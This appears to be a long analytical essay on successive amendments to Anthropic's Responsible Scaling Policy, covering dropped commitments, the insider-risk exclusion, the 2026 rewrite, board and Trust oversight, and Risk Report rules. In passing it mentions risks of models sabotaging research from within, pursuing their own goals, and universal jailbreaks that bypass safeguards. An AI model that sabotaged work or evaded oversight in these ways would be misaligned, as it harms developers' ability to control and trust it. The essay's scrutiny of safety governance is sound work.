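In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped the promise altogether. Instead, it committed to reviewing all its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. It would describe the safeguards needed for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. For example, version 1.0 required the company to define ASL-4 and write the tests for it before training its first ASL-3 model. Under version 2.1, it could train and release that model after reviewing its thresholds, and wait to describe the ASL-4 safeguards until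 a model was about to need them.

In the changelog, Anthropic said the old promise added needless complexity because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be well ahead in biology but behind in AI research, so asking which single level it has reached may make little sense. The new thresholds illustrate this, since AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, required only ASL-3 security.

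But this is an objection to grouping thresholds into levels, and the old promise was valuable mostly for its timing. Anthropic could have promised, for each type of risk separately, to define the next threshold and its tests before training a model that crossed the current one. Anthropic does not explain in the changelog why it chose not to.

Version 2.1 also tightened the policy in places, adding a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Version 2.0 had a single threshold for automating AI research, with ASL-3 security as a minimum and something stronger expected. Version 2.1 split it in two. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 security standard and explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. At the upper threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, it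 needed at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic had therefore set some thresholds above ASL-3, in line with its original promise, but it left most details of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update".

In the changelog, Anthropic announced the new commitment and stated directly afterwards that it had decided not to keep the old one. A marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's page of updates, also discussed the change. The page itself described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and listed the new thresholds and the new commitment but not the dropped one, so someone who read only that summary would have thought that Anthropic had only added to the policy.

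### Version 2.2 and the insider exclusion

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to give Anthropic strong protection against most attempts to steal model weights. It covers theft by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. It excludes a few very capable attackers, including state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Version 2.2 changed how far the standard covers employees.

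Versions 2.0 and 2.1 required Anthropic to guard against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, such as an employee working for a skilled foreign intelligence service. Version 2.2 required it to guard only against "basic insider risk", and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state.

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as one who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no access to them, even temporarily. An engineer of ordinary ability who may request an hour on those systems therefore counts as sophisticated. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, who are the employees best placed to steal a model.

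The change probably made little difference for state-compromised insiders, because the main text already excluded state programmes that used insiders against Anthropic. It mattered more for employees with no link to a state, such as someone with a grudge or someone taking bribes from a criminal gang. It also left unclear whether Anthropic must defend against a gang that has bribed an engineer with access. Organised crime and corporate espionage were still on the list of threats the company had to guard against, and recruiting an employee is an obvious way for either to get at the weights.

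Anthropic defended the exclusion by arguing that the harms it feared at this level were more likely to happen without theft. The weapons threshold is about people with basic technical training, so the danger comes from large numbers of them using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought theft was a less likely cause of this than a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any topic. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they didn't change the overall risk much. For AI that automates research, the company mainly worried about models sabotaging its work from within, which generally doesn't involve theft.

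The argument has some force, since a jailbreak can spread quickly to many users and needs no inside help. But if an employee stole the weights and published them, anyone with suitable computers could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic can block a jailbreak once it learns of it, but it could not recall published weights. Insider theft might therefore account for a good part of the risk even if it is much less likely than a jailbreak. In the changelog, the company did not estimate either probability or state how many employees had access.

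Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect. It was the first model the company released under ASL-3 protections. Anthropic called the protections precautionary because it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. But it could not rule this out, so the policy required Anthropic to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

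Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that Anthropic had quietly weakened its security requirements about a week before the release. He welcomed the new protections but objected to a company lowering a standard at the last minute in order to meet it. A journalist who had written about the abandoned ASL-4 promise thought the security change was more serious. Another commenter agreed that the change was bad but thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions against them.

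The dates fit Greenblatt's interpretation but don't prove it. Staff putting the standard into practice for the first time would naturally have studied its footnotes just before the release, and might have concluded that this one served little purpose. It would help to know whether Anthropic could have met the old standard by 22 May, but the company did not address this in its explanation.

If it could not, it could have delayed the release or relied on a clause allowing the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, as long as they shared the plan with the board and the Trust. Amending the policy required the board's consent, so on paper it involved more oversight than using temporary measures. But the amendment lowered the requirement permanently, while temporary measures would have left it in place.

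Anthropic also loosened the insider clause in steps. The ASL-3 security measures of 2023, reproduced in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, called for insider threat programmes with "multi-party controls", so that nobody could act alone. Version 2.0 replaced this with a promise to deal with most insider risk, with one narrow exception. Version 2.2 widened the exception to cover everyone with access to the relevant systems. A director who compared version 2.2 only with version 2.1 would have seen an edit to a footnote, which Anthropic called "a minor revision" on its page of updates, but the difference from the 2023 text is much larger.

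### The spokesperson's reply

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the same journalist reported that the company might have abandoned its promise to define ASL-4 first. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the changes of October 2024. After the story appeared, the company added that its current policy did define thresholds for ASL-4. This was true, but the original promise also covered tests to give early warning that a model was nearing those thresholds, which the new policy did not describe in detail.

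The journalist also asked what a commitment meant if a company could walk it back without public scrutiny. The spokesperson disagreed that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time", saying the company had "a defined process" for updates and was rigorous in how it changed its commitments. The spokesperson quoted the amendment rule in support.

The reply shows that a rule existed and that management could not formally change the policy alone. It also lets the public hold Anthropic to that rule. If the board turned out never to have approved version 2.2, the company would have broken a written procedure that its spokesperson had cited.

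However, the rule sets no minimum period between amendments, so Anthropic can update the policy whenever the board is willing to approve a change. It adopted version 2.2 only six weeks after version 2.1. The rule also does not show how hard it was to get the board's approval when the Trust had chosen only one of the four directors.

The journalist's question was also about public scrutiny, which depends on publication rather than board approval. Anthropic's record on publication is better than the question implied. It published the text of both 2025 amendments and recorded the changes. Greenblatt spotted the insider exclusion within about a week, and the journalist found the dropped promise within two months. But the amendments were already in force when the two wrote about them, and Anthropic's own summaries had described them as minor.

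*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published in February 2026 by someone at Anthropic, was franker about how far the policy bound the company. It said that Anthropic "has always had the ability to revise the RSP", and that the policy had always included a warning that key commitments might change if other developers did not make similar ones. The author conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself more tightly than it was.

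The rule calls for consulting the trustees on every change, however small, but no change needs their approval. The journalist's suggestion that Anthropic clearly flag any change important enough to need the Trust's approval would therefore apply to none. The company could have given a stronger answer by stating when the board approved version 2.2 and whether the trustees knew that "sophisticated" covered any employee who could request access to the weights.

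## Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise at the centre of the earlier versions. In version 2.2, Anthropic had called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which meant delaying models if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic now commits to a modest set of measures regardless of what its competitors do, and recommends a more demanding set that it does not promise to follow alone.

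### Plans, recommendations and public goals

Anthropic sets out the two standards side by side for four dangerous capabilities.

| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
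| Help expert-backed teams make new kinds of weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats | The same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND Security Level 4 |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the systems' abilities, their tendencies and the company's monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not do this |
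| Automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the Security Level 4 standard would protect model weights from state-level attackers. It corresponds to the old ASL-4 security standard. Anthropic had promised at least that level of security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, but now only recommends it. The rewrite weakened the company's promises about future models but kept its existing safeguards.

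Anthropic replaced the old promise with two kinds of public document. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and does not treat them as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from the company's models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. They also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if these pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that a model poses a serious risk and go ahead anyway, as long as it explains why.

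Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, the situation that most worries the company. Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation has arisen.

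The rewrite also removed AI R&D-4, the threshold for models that can do an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Version 3.0 kept only the much higher threshold of doubling the pace of progress.

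The timing was similar to that of version 2.2, which narrowed a security standard eight days before a model had to meet it. This time less was at stake in the short term. Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required only the security Anthropic already had and a written case about the risk from models' own goals. The company was already publishing reports on sabotage by its models, which cover similar ground. Crossing the higher thresholds would have required far more of the company.

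### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all held back, but anyone who held back alone would lose out. The danger to the world depends on every developer's models. If Anthropic paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research, so the pause could increase the danger. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

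This is a good argument for making promises conditional on what rivals do, but the old promise was already conditional. A footnote added in version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was less careful. As Williams and Freund point out, the rewrite changed the starting point from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax to weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

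The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross a threshold before its rivals do. Under the footnote, it could lower its safeguards only after a careless rival had crossed first.

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the revision, gave a somewhat different account of the race in a personal post explaining the changes. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he does not see the race as a coordination problem. If he is right, a promise to hold back when others do will rarely take effect, and only governments could slow everyone down. He expected the new commitments that depend on competitors to do little good or harm.

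Critics replied that a company with this view should be demanding regulation much more loudly. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning implied it should, though they recognised the political climate was difficult. One reader of Karnofsky's post argued that Anthropic's leaders had helped create that climate by repeatedly dismissing the idea of a pause.

Karnofsky's second argument was that the old rules discouraged honest risk assessment. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds for weapons and AI research within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the model weights from state-backed thieves by then except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff therefore knew that declaring a threshold crossed could badly damage the company. Karnofsky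 felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short of the thresholds. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted it to be able to report a danger without having to shut down its work.

The pressure he describes is easy to believe, especially given how much the February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 relied on judgement. It arose because the people responsible for the company's success also decided whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under version 2.2 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision, and they still have the final say on Risk Reports in most cases. Anthropic could have kept the promise and dealt with the pressure by giving the decision to the Trust or an outside evaluator. That would not have addressed the worry about competitors, which is therefore the main argument for dropping the promise.

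Anthropic could also have waited until it needed to use the footnote. Karnofsky rejected this because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible sets of goals in the meantime. He also thought that a last-minute change would teach other developers to scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Acting early also let the directors consider the change without a finished model being held back by a threshold. Mowshowitz, who thought Anthropic had broken important promises, still gave it credit for saying so in advance.

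### How the rewrite won approval

Work on the rewrite began more than a year before it took effect. An Anthropic employee recalled that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Karnofsky joined the company full-time that month, with the RSP as his main focus, and started pushing for the change in February. When the board approved versions 2.1 and 2.2, in March and May 2025, some staff were already discussing whether to give up the policy's central promise. It is unclear whether the directors knew this when they voted.

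According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic's executives discussed the change for nearly a year. Dario Amodei decided to go ahead in February 2026, and he and the board approved the new policy unanimously. By then, the employee said, a draft close to the final text had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Mowshowitz later wrote that he had confirmed the board approved the changes only "very recently". If the directors voted after Amodei decided, they did so within a few weeks. Anthropic published the policy on the day it took effect.

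The board may have voted quickly after long consideration. Two of the six directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company and probably followed the work throughout. The others may have seen drafts in 2025 or received a nearly finished text in February. Anthropic has not published any minutes or drafts that would show which.

The unanimous vote is more informative, because all three directors elected by the Trust must have supported the rewrite. It therefore did not depend on the chief executive's power to break a tie. But those directors may not have had the votes to block it, and directors who expect to lose sometimes go along with a decision after raising objections in private. The vote also does not show whether anyone won concessions beforehand.

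Less is known about the Trust's role. The amendment rule required the board to consult the trustees, so they presumably gave their views. There is no public record of when Anthropic consulted them, what they said or whether the draft changed as a result. No trustee or Trust-elected director appears to have spoken publicly about the rewrite since.

A Semafor report seems to suggest otherwise, as it attributed a remark about Anthropic "tying [ourselves] to the mast" to a board member. But the phrase matches Karnofsky's post, and he is a staff member who did not sit on the board. The closest thing to a director's explanation comes from Dario Amodei. Semafor reported that he and the head of Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators. But as chief executive, Amodei was also one of the two people responsible for proposing the amendment,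 so his view is little evidence of how the board examined it.

Others saw previews of the drafts and asked Karnofsky many questions, and staff debated whether the Roadmap would motivate the company as strongly as the threat of a pause had. Karnofsky's post also identifies a weakness that remained in Version 3.0, which requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. He thought this requirement should ideally start at a somewhat lower level of capability, and partly blamed a lack of time for the higher threshold.

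An approver could have sent the draft back over a flaw like this. The rewrite had no outside deadline, and its chief author already thought a lower threshold would be better. The directors and trustees may not have noticed the problem, or may have preferred to adopt the policy and correct it later. Karnofsky wanted to move quickly because he believed the old rules were distorting the company's safety work every day.

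### Whether the old policy was a commitment

Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the RSP. He regarded the 2023 policy as a first version that the company would improve, and never saw a voluntary pause as one of its main purposes. He hoped the policy would push staff to build safeguards and give regulators something to copy. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for bad reasons, but that people should not treat every loosening as dishonourable.

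The text supports him on the basic point. Every version of the RSP included a rule for amending it, and readers could see that the rule did not require an outsider's consent. He is less convincing when he adds that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 version had only the narrow emergency clause, and version 2.0 added the broader exception. Someone who relied on the original text had good reason to think that Anthropic would drop its central promise only in desperate circumstances.

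Anthropic also did not use the exception in February 2026. No competitor had triggered it, and the company wrote that the situation it feared was still in the future. Anthropic changed the promise through an ordinary amendment, so the only formal protection was the board's judgement.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. He said employees had told him so more than a dozen times and invited him to hold the company to it. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. He exempted Karnofsky, whose comments to him had been clear and consistent.

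Most of these conversations were private, but an earlier public exchange supports the same conclusion. A critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. A researcher at the company replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the document. After the rewrite, the researcher said he had meant only that the text drew clear lines, and had not claimed that they would never change. Habryka answered that the text left out the most important condition, which was that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea when the time came.

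Another employee largely accepted the criticism. He wrote that much of the 2023 text, and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he counted himself among those who had shown poor judgement. Williams and Freund also concluded that Anthropic had given the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Although staff don't speak for a company's board, Anthropic benefited if the staff's assurances helped it recruit people worried about AI or made critics less hostile, and it could easily have issued a correction.

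It is less clear how much people relied on those assurances. One commenter said that many people had based career decisions on them. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised that he had seen so few specific examples of who had promised what to whom.

Habryka claims more generally that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. This goes slightly too far as a description of the RSP. Karnofsky spent about a year on the change, and management could not make it without the board. A commitment can also constrain a company even if it can be undone. A company that needs its lender's permission to sell a factory is constrained, even though the lender may agree.

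That constraint works because the lender has its own reasons to refuse. Normally, only the person who receives a promise can release the other party from it. The RSP was a promise to the public, which had no way to give or withhold consent. The Trust came closest to representing the public, but it could only advise. The board could refuse, and half its members owed their seats to the Trust, but it also governed the company that had made the promise. Habryka's criticism is therefore stronger if the board merely followed management than if it seriously considered refusing.

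A third Anthropic employee replied to critics that amending a policy is completely different from violating it. His examples of serious violations included misleading statements in a Risk Report and retaliation against someone who reports a breach. He also denied that the company had dropped the old rules because they had become expensive. He thought following them would have led to bad results.

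He is right that the difference matters. If a company changes its policy openly, with the consent its rules require, outsiders have a chance to respond before it acts on the new text, which they don't have if it breaks the policy in secret. But some of his critics asked why this should reassure anyone if the company would predictably amend each rule once it became too burdensome. A perfect compliance record would then mean only that the company amended its rules before it broke them. Anthropic followed its procedure, but it remains unclear whether that procedure could have stopped a change.

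The two sides agreed more than the tone of their argument suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody thought Anthropic should pause senselessly just because it had said it would.

### Who could have stopped it

If even the critics accepted that the old policy had to be replaced, an independent approver might well have agreed to the rewrite, but it could have required further commitments in return. Williams and Freund suggested several that Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, including minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. They thought such measures would burden Anthropic relatively little.

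The old policy was supposed to stop a release automatically if safeguards were missing. Now a release usually depends on a judgement by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the directors afterwards. The suggested mandatory board vote would partly make up for the loss of the automatic stop by putting that judgement to people who don't run the company day to day. It would not protect the policy itself, because the same board could later remove the vote requirement.

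Williams and Freund, who wrote in a personal capacity, at first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, which it said would leave it behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when necessary, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about the dangers. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

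Anthropic could also have decided on the policy differently. It could have published the draft for comment, printed the trustees' advice beside the final text, or asked for the Trust's approval, which the rule did not require. Its decision not to seek approval is more noticeable because the new policy requires the Trust's approval when a particular Risk Report relies heavily on competitors' conduct to justify the risk. Anthropic needed only the trustees' advice to build the whole policy around the same argument.

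Mowshowitz doubted that the Trust would have made much difference. Writing about the rewrite in April 2026, he had little faith in the Trust, given its members and Anthropic's past actions, and thought the company had missed an important opportunity by not strengthening it. After Anthropic filed to sell shares that autumn, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described the Trust as looking like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and concluded that the founders could overrule it with the employees' support.

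This criticism is about the trustees' expertise more than their legal power. A trustee could understand boards and public policy and still struggle to judge whether a company can protect its model weights from a foreign government. Karnofsky's case for the rewrite relied heavily on questions like this. Without their own technical staff, the trustees might not have examined the change more closely even if they had held a veto.

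The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, was more worried about the effect on other companies. Its early 2026 newsletter issue, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and give companies a reason to loosen them further. No single company's board is well placed to break such a cycle. Anthropic's directors could sincerely decide that their company should not hold back alone, and a rival's directors could then cite that decision in making their own.

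CAIS organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut. The signatories accuse Anthropic of trading on its reputation for safety after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and declare that it "is not a safe AI company". The accompanying announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (CAIS, 2026), called the coalition rare. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of the organisers' three main charges was that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

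Anthropic announced the February rewrite, published the full text and gave its reasons. An executive discussed it with *Time*, and the employee who led the work wrote thousands of words defending it, so "quietly" is a poor description. The word fits the 2025 amendments better, because Anthropic described those as minor. It might also fit the rewrite's approval, about which the company has disclosed very little, but the signatories do not make that complaint. Several of them are law professors, including Lawrence Lessig and Katharina Pistor, yet the statement mentions neither the board nor the Trust and proposes no change to how Anthropic amends its policy.

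The statement appealed to public opinion, the main check left when a company's own bodies agree to a change. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. In the same week, Anthropic raised over $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. Some buyers may not have known about the rewrite, and others may have preferred a company that no longer promised to stop.

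## Anthropic's amendments after February 2026

Anthropic amended the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, version 3.2 on 29 April, version 3.3 on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

These amendments did not change February's main decision, so Anthropic still does not promise to hold back a dangerous model while careless competitors go ahead with theirs. They changed the rules for Risk Reports and reworded two capability thresholds. The table classifies the main changes by their effect on Anthropic's obligations, regardless of what the company called them.

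| Version | Change | Effect | Reason for the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | New definition of the automated-research threshold | Mixed | A forecast can now cross it, but a gain in researchers' productivity alone cannot |
| 3.1 | Feedback on draft Risk Reports need not come from separate reviewers | Loosening | The authors' close colleagues can supply it |
| 3.1 | Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it | Clarifying | It was already free to do so |
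| 3.2 | The Trust can request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Tightening | Management can no longer choose reviewers over the trustees' objection |
| 3.3 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed | It covers less destructive weapons but demands more of the model |
| 3.3 | Fewer triggers for reports on individual models | Loosening | Internal models need one only for risks from misalignment or automated research |
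| 3.4 | A second baseline for the automated-research threshold | Loosening | The threshold can only become harder to cross |
| 3.4 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees | Loosening | All regular-clearance staff used to receive them |
| 3.4 | Reports describe the position up to 30 days before publication | Loosening | The newest models can wait for the next report |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Tightening | Readers learn that something is missing |
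| 3.4 | Several outside reviewers may divide up a report | Clarifying | At least one of them must still see each section |

Anthropic gave two slightly different accounts of version 3.1. On its policy page, Anthropic described two minor updates, made after readers pointed out unclear wording, and said that neither significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it listed a third change, about internal feedback, and conceded that the new threshold definition involved "some substantive changes".

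A small change to the feedback requirement affects who checks management's work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in a draft Risk Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) only requires the company to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which it may use to improve the draft. Anthropic could have allowed this use of feedback and still required separate reviewers.

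The weapons threshold in version 3.3 is harder to classify. The old definition covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new one includes weapons about as destructive as the pandemic. It also compares the model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline does not rise as newer models become common. But the model must now be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing the agent to deploying it. A model that doubled a team's chances without replacing the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought replacing a specialist was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one.

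Anthropic included the 30-day gap in version 3.4 so that staff could write more thorough reports without having to add last-minute developments. A model released just after the cut-off could therefore go up to seven months without a full report, since the next report may come six months after the previous one is published. A separate rule partly addresses this by requiring an analysis whenever Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public.

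### The Trust's powers over Risk Reports

Management normally approves Risk Reports on its own. But since version 3.0, both the board and the Trust must approve a report if marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

If Anthropic concluded that its models could help terrorists make a weapon, it would need the trustees' consent to justify proceeding mainly on the grounds that terrorists could get the same help from a competitor. Nowhere else in the policy can the trustees refuse to endorse Anthropic's case for proceeding.

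The exception applies only when the comparison plays a "major" role in the decision. Williams and Freund describe it as covering any decision "partly based" on marginal risk, but partial reliance only requires Anthropic to add more analysis, for example of its competitors' safeguards and its own lobbying for regulation. The policy does not specify who decides whether the role is "major". If management decides, it can avoid needing the Trust's approval by arguing that the absolute risk is low.

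The effect of a refusal is also unclear. Anthropic does not time its Risk Reports to its launches, so a report may cover models that customers have used for weeks. The policy does not require the company to withdraw a model if the trustees reject the report.

Version 3.2 let the trustees request outside reviews. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Trust can request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, however capable the models are. This partly fixes the weakness that Karnofsky identified in February, when the policy required outside review only for some reports on "highly capable" models.

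The same amendment changed how Anthropic picks the reviewers. Anthropic previously had to consult both the board and the Trust. It now has to consult the board and get the Trust's approval; for amendments to the policy, those roles are reversed. Requiring approval from someone other than management helps because a reviewer who wants more work from Anthropic has a reason to be lenient. Reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed and may publish criticism if they don't reveal confidential information.

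These powers have limits. A review that the trustees request can be private, so the public might never learn of it. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The trustees may therefore have to decide on a report before they know what the reviewers think. Anthropic hopes to have the reviewers' comments come first, and may later require this.

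### Whether the Trust asked for these powers or has used them

There is no public evidence that the trustees asked for the powers in version 3.2. Anthropic listed these powers in the changelog without giving a reason, although it explained versions 3.1 and 3.4 at some length.

The amendment took effect during the few weeks when directors elected by the Trust held a majority of the board. The new majority may have wanted more information, or the trustees may have used their stronger position to ask for it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose every amendment, and they had other reasons to act. Karnofsky had already called the review requirement too narrow, and Williams and Freund had criticised how much the new system relied on self-reporting. A draft may also have existed before the Trust's directors gained their majority.

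Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested an external review of the August 2026 Risk Report, and wrote that he would request one next time if he were a trustee. The approval requirement probably did not apply to the report's discussion of automated research, because Anthropic based its argument there on low absolute risk.

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's February and August reports anyway. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the February report's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. When METR (2026) published the review in May, it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines anticipated in a revised version of the review. If METR's reviews counted as external reviews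 under the policy, the trustees should have approved the choice of METR for the August one, which came after version 3.2. That would be a use of their power, though a less demanding one than requesting a review that management did not want.

The August review also shows that the process can be slow. The report described the position as of 15 July, so the 30-day rule required Anthropic to publish it by 14 August. METR published its review of the automated-research section on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after that deadline. Trustees who waited for such a review before forming a view would have been judging models that Anthropic had already replaced.

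### Whether the board could take the powers back

The Trust's rights of approval are part of the RSP, which the board can amend after consulting the trustees. As the policy is worded, the board could therefore remove those rights without the Trust's consent.

If the trustees refused to approve a report that relies heavily on competitors' conduct, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose an amendment removing the Trust from the approval clause. The board would consult the trustees, hear their objections, and vote. If the amendment passed, Anthropic could publish the new text the same day and then issue the report with only the board's approval. Each step would comply with the amendment rule.

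The main restraint is the Trust's power to elect four of the seven directors, which is why Kahn could describe it as the trust that controls Anthropic's board. Those four directors would probably not vote to strip the trustees of a power during a dispute. As with any amendment, this protection is weaker if one of those four seats is empty or if the directors in them side with management, which they might do if refusing would badly hurt the company.

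Publicity is another restraint. Anthropic would have to record the deletion in the changelog, and critics would notice that it had removed the trustees' veto. But outsiders might not know that the trustees had just used it, because the policy does not require Anthropic to disclose a refusal. The company could present the deletion as a simplification, and the trustees could contradict it if they were free to speak. They already have one regular outlet, since they supplied the closing commentary for Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year.

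A short clause would remove the asymmetry by requiring the Trust's approval for any amendment that reduces the Trust's own powers, and for any amendment to the clause itself. Without the second requirement, the board could delete the clause and then reduce the Trust's powers. Anthropic could still update the technical parts of the policy quickly, because the trustees would have no veto over thresholds or safeguards. The best argument against the clause is that trustees could use it to preserve a badly designed review process. That seems a modest drawback, since they would need to agree only when a change reduced their role.

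Management would have little need for such an amendment, because it could more easily write a report concluding that the absolute risk is low. The comparison with competitors would then play only a minor role, and the Trust would have no vote. An amendment that defined "major role", or let the trustees decide when the term applied, might protect their vote more than a rule against deletion.

### The automated-research threshold

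Anthropic has changed the definition of this threshold twice since February. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting models speed it up further. Anthropic has acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic judges | What one model could do | The pace of progress, or whether its models could replace its whole research staff | The same as version 3.1 |
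| Pace that must double | AI progress from 2018 to 2024 | The pace expected without significant help from AI | That pace and the fastest sustained pace seen without such help |
| Whether a forecast is enough | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Further acceleration | Not required | The trend "could lead to" it | The trend "seems likely to lead to" it |

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times, so two years of progress in one would be a gain of 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity is a lower threshold, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. Version 3.0 could be read as requiring only doubled productivity, but Anthropic ruled out that reading in April.

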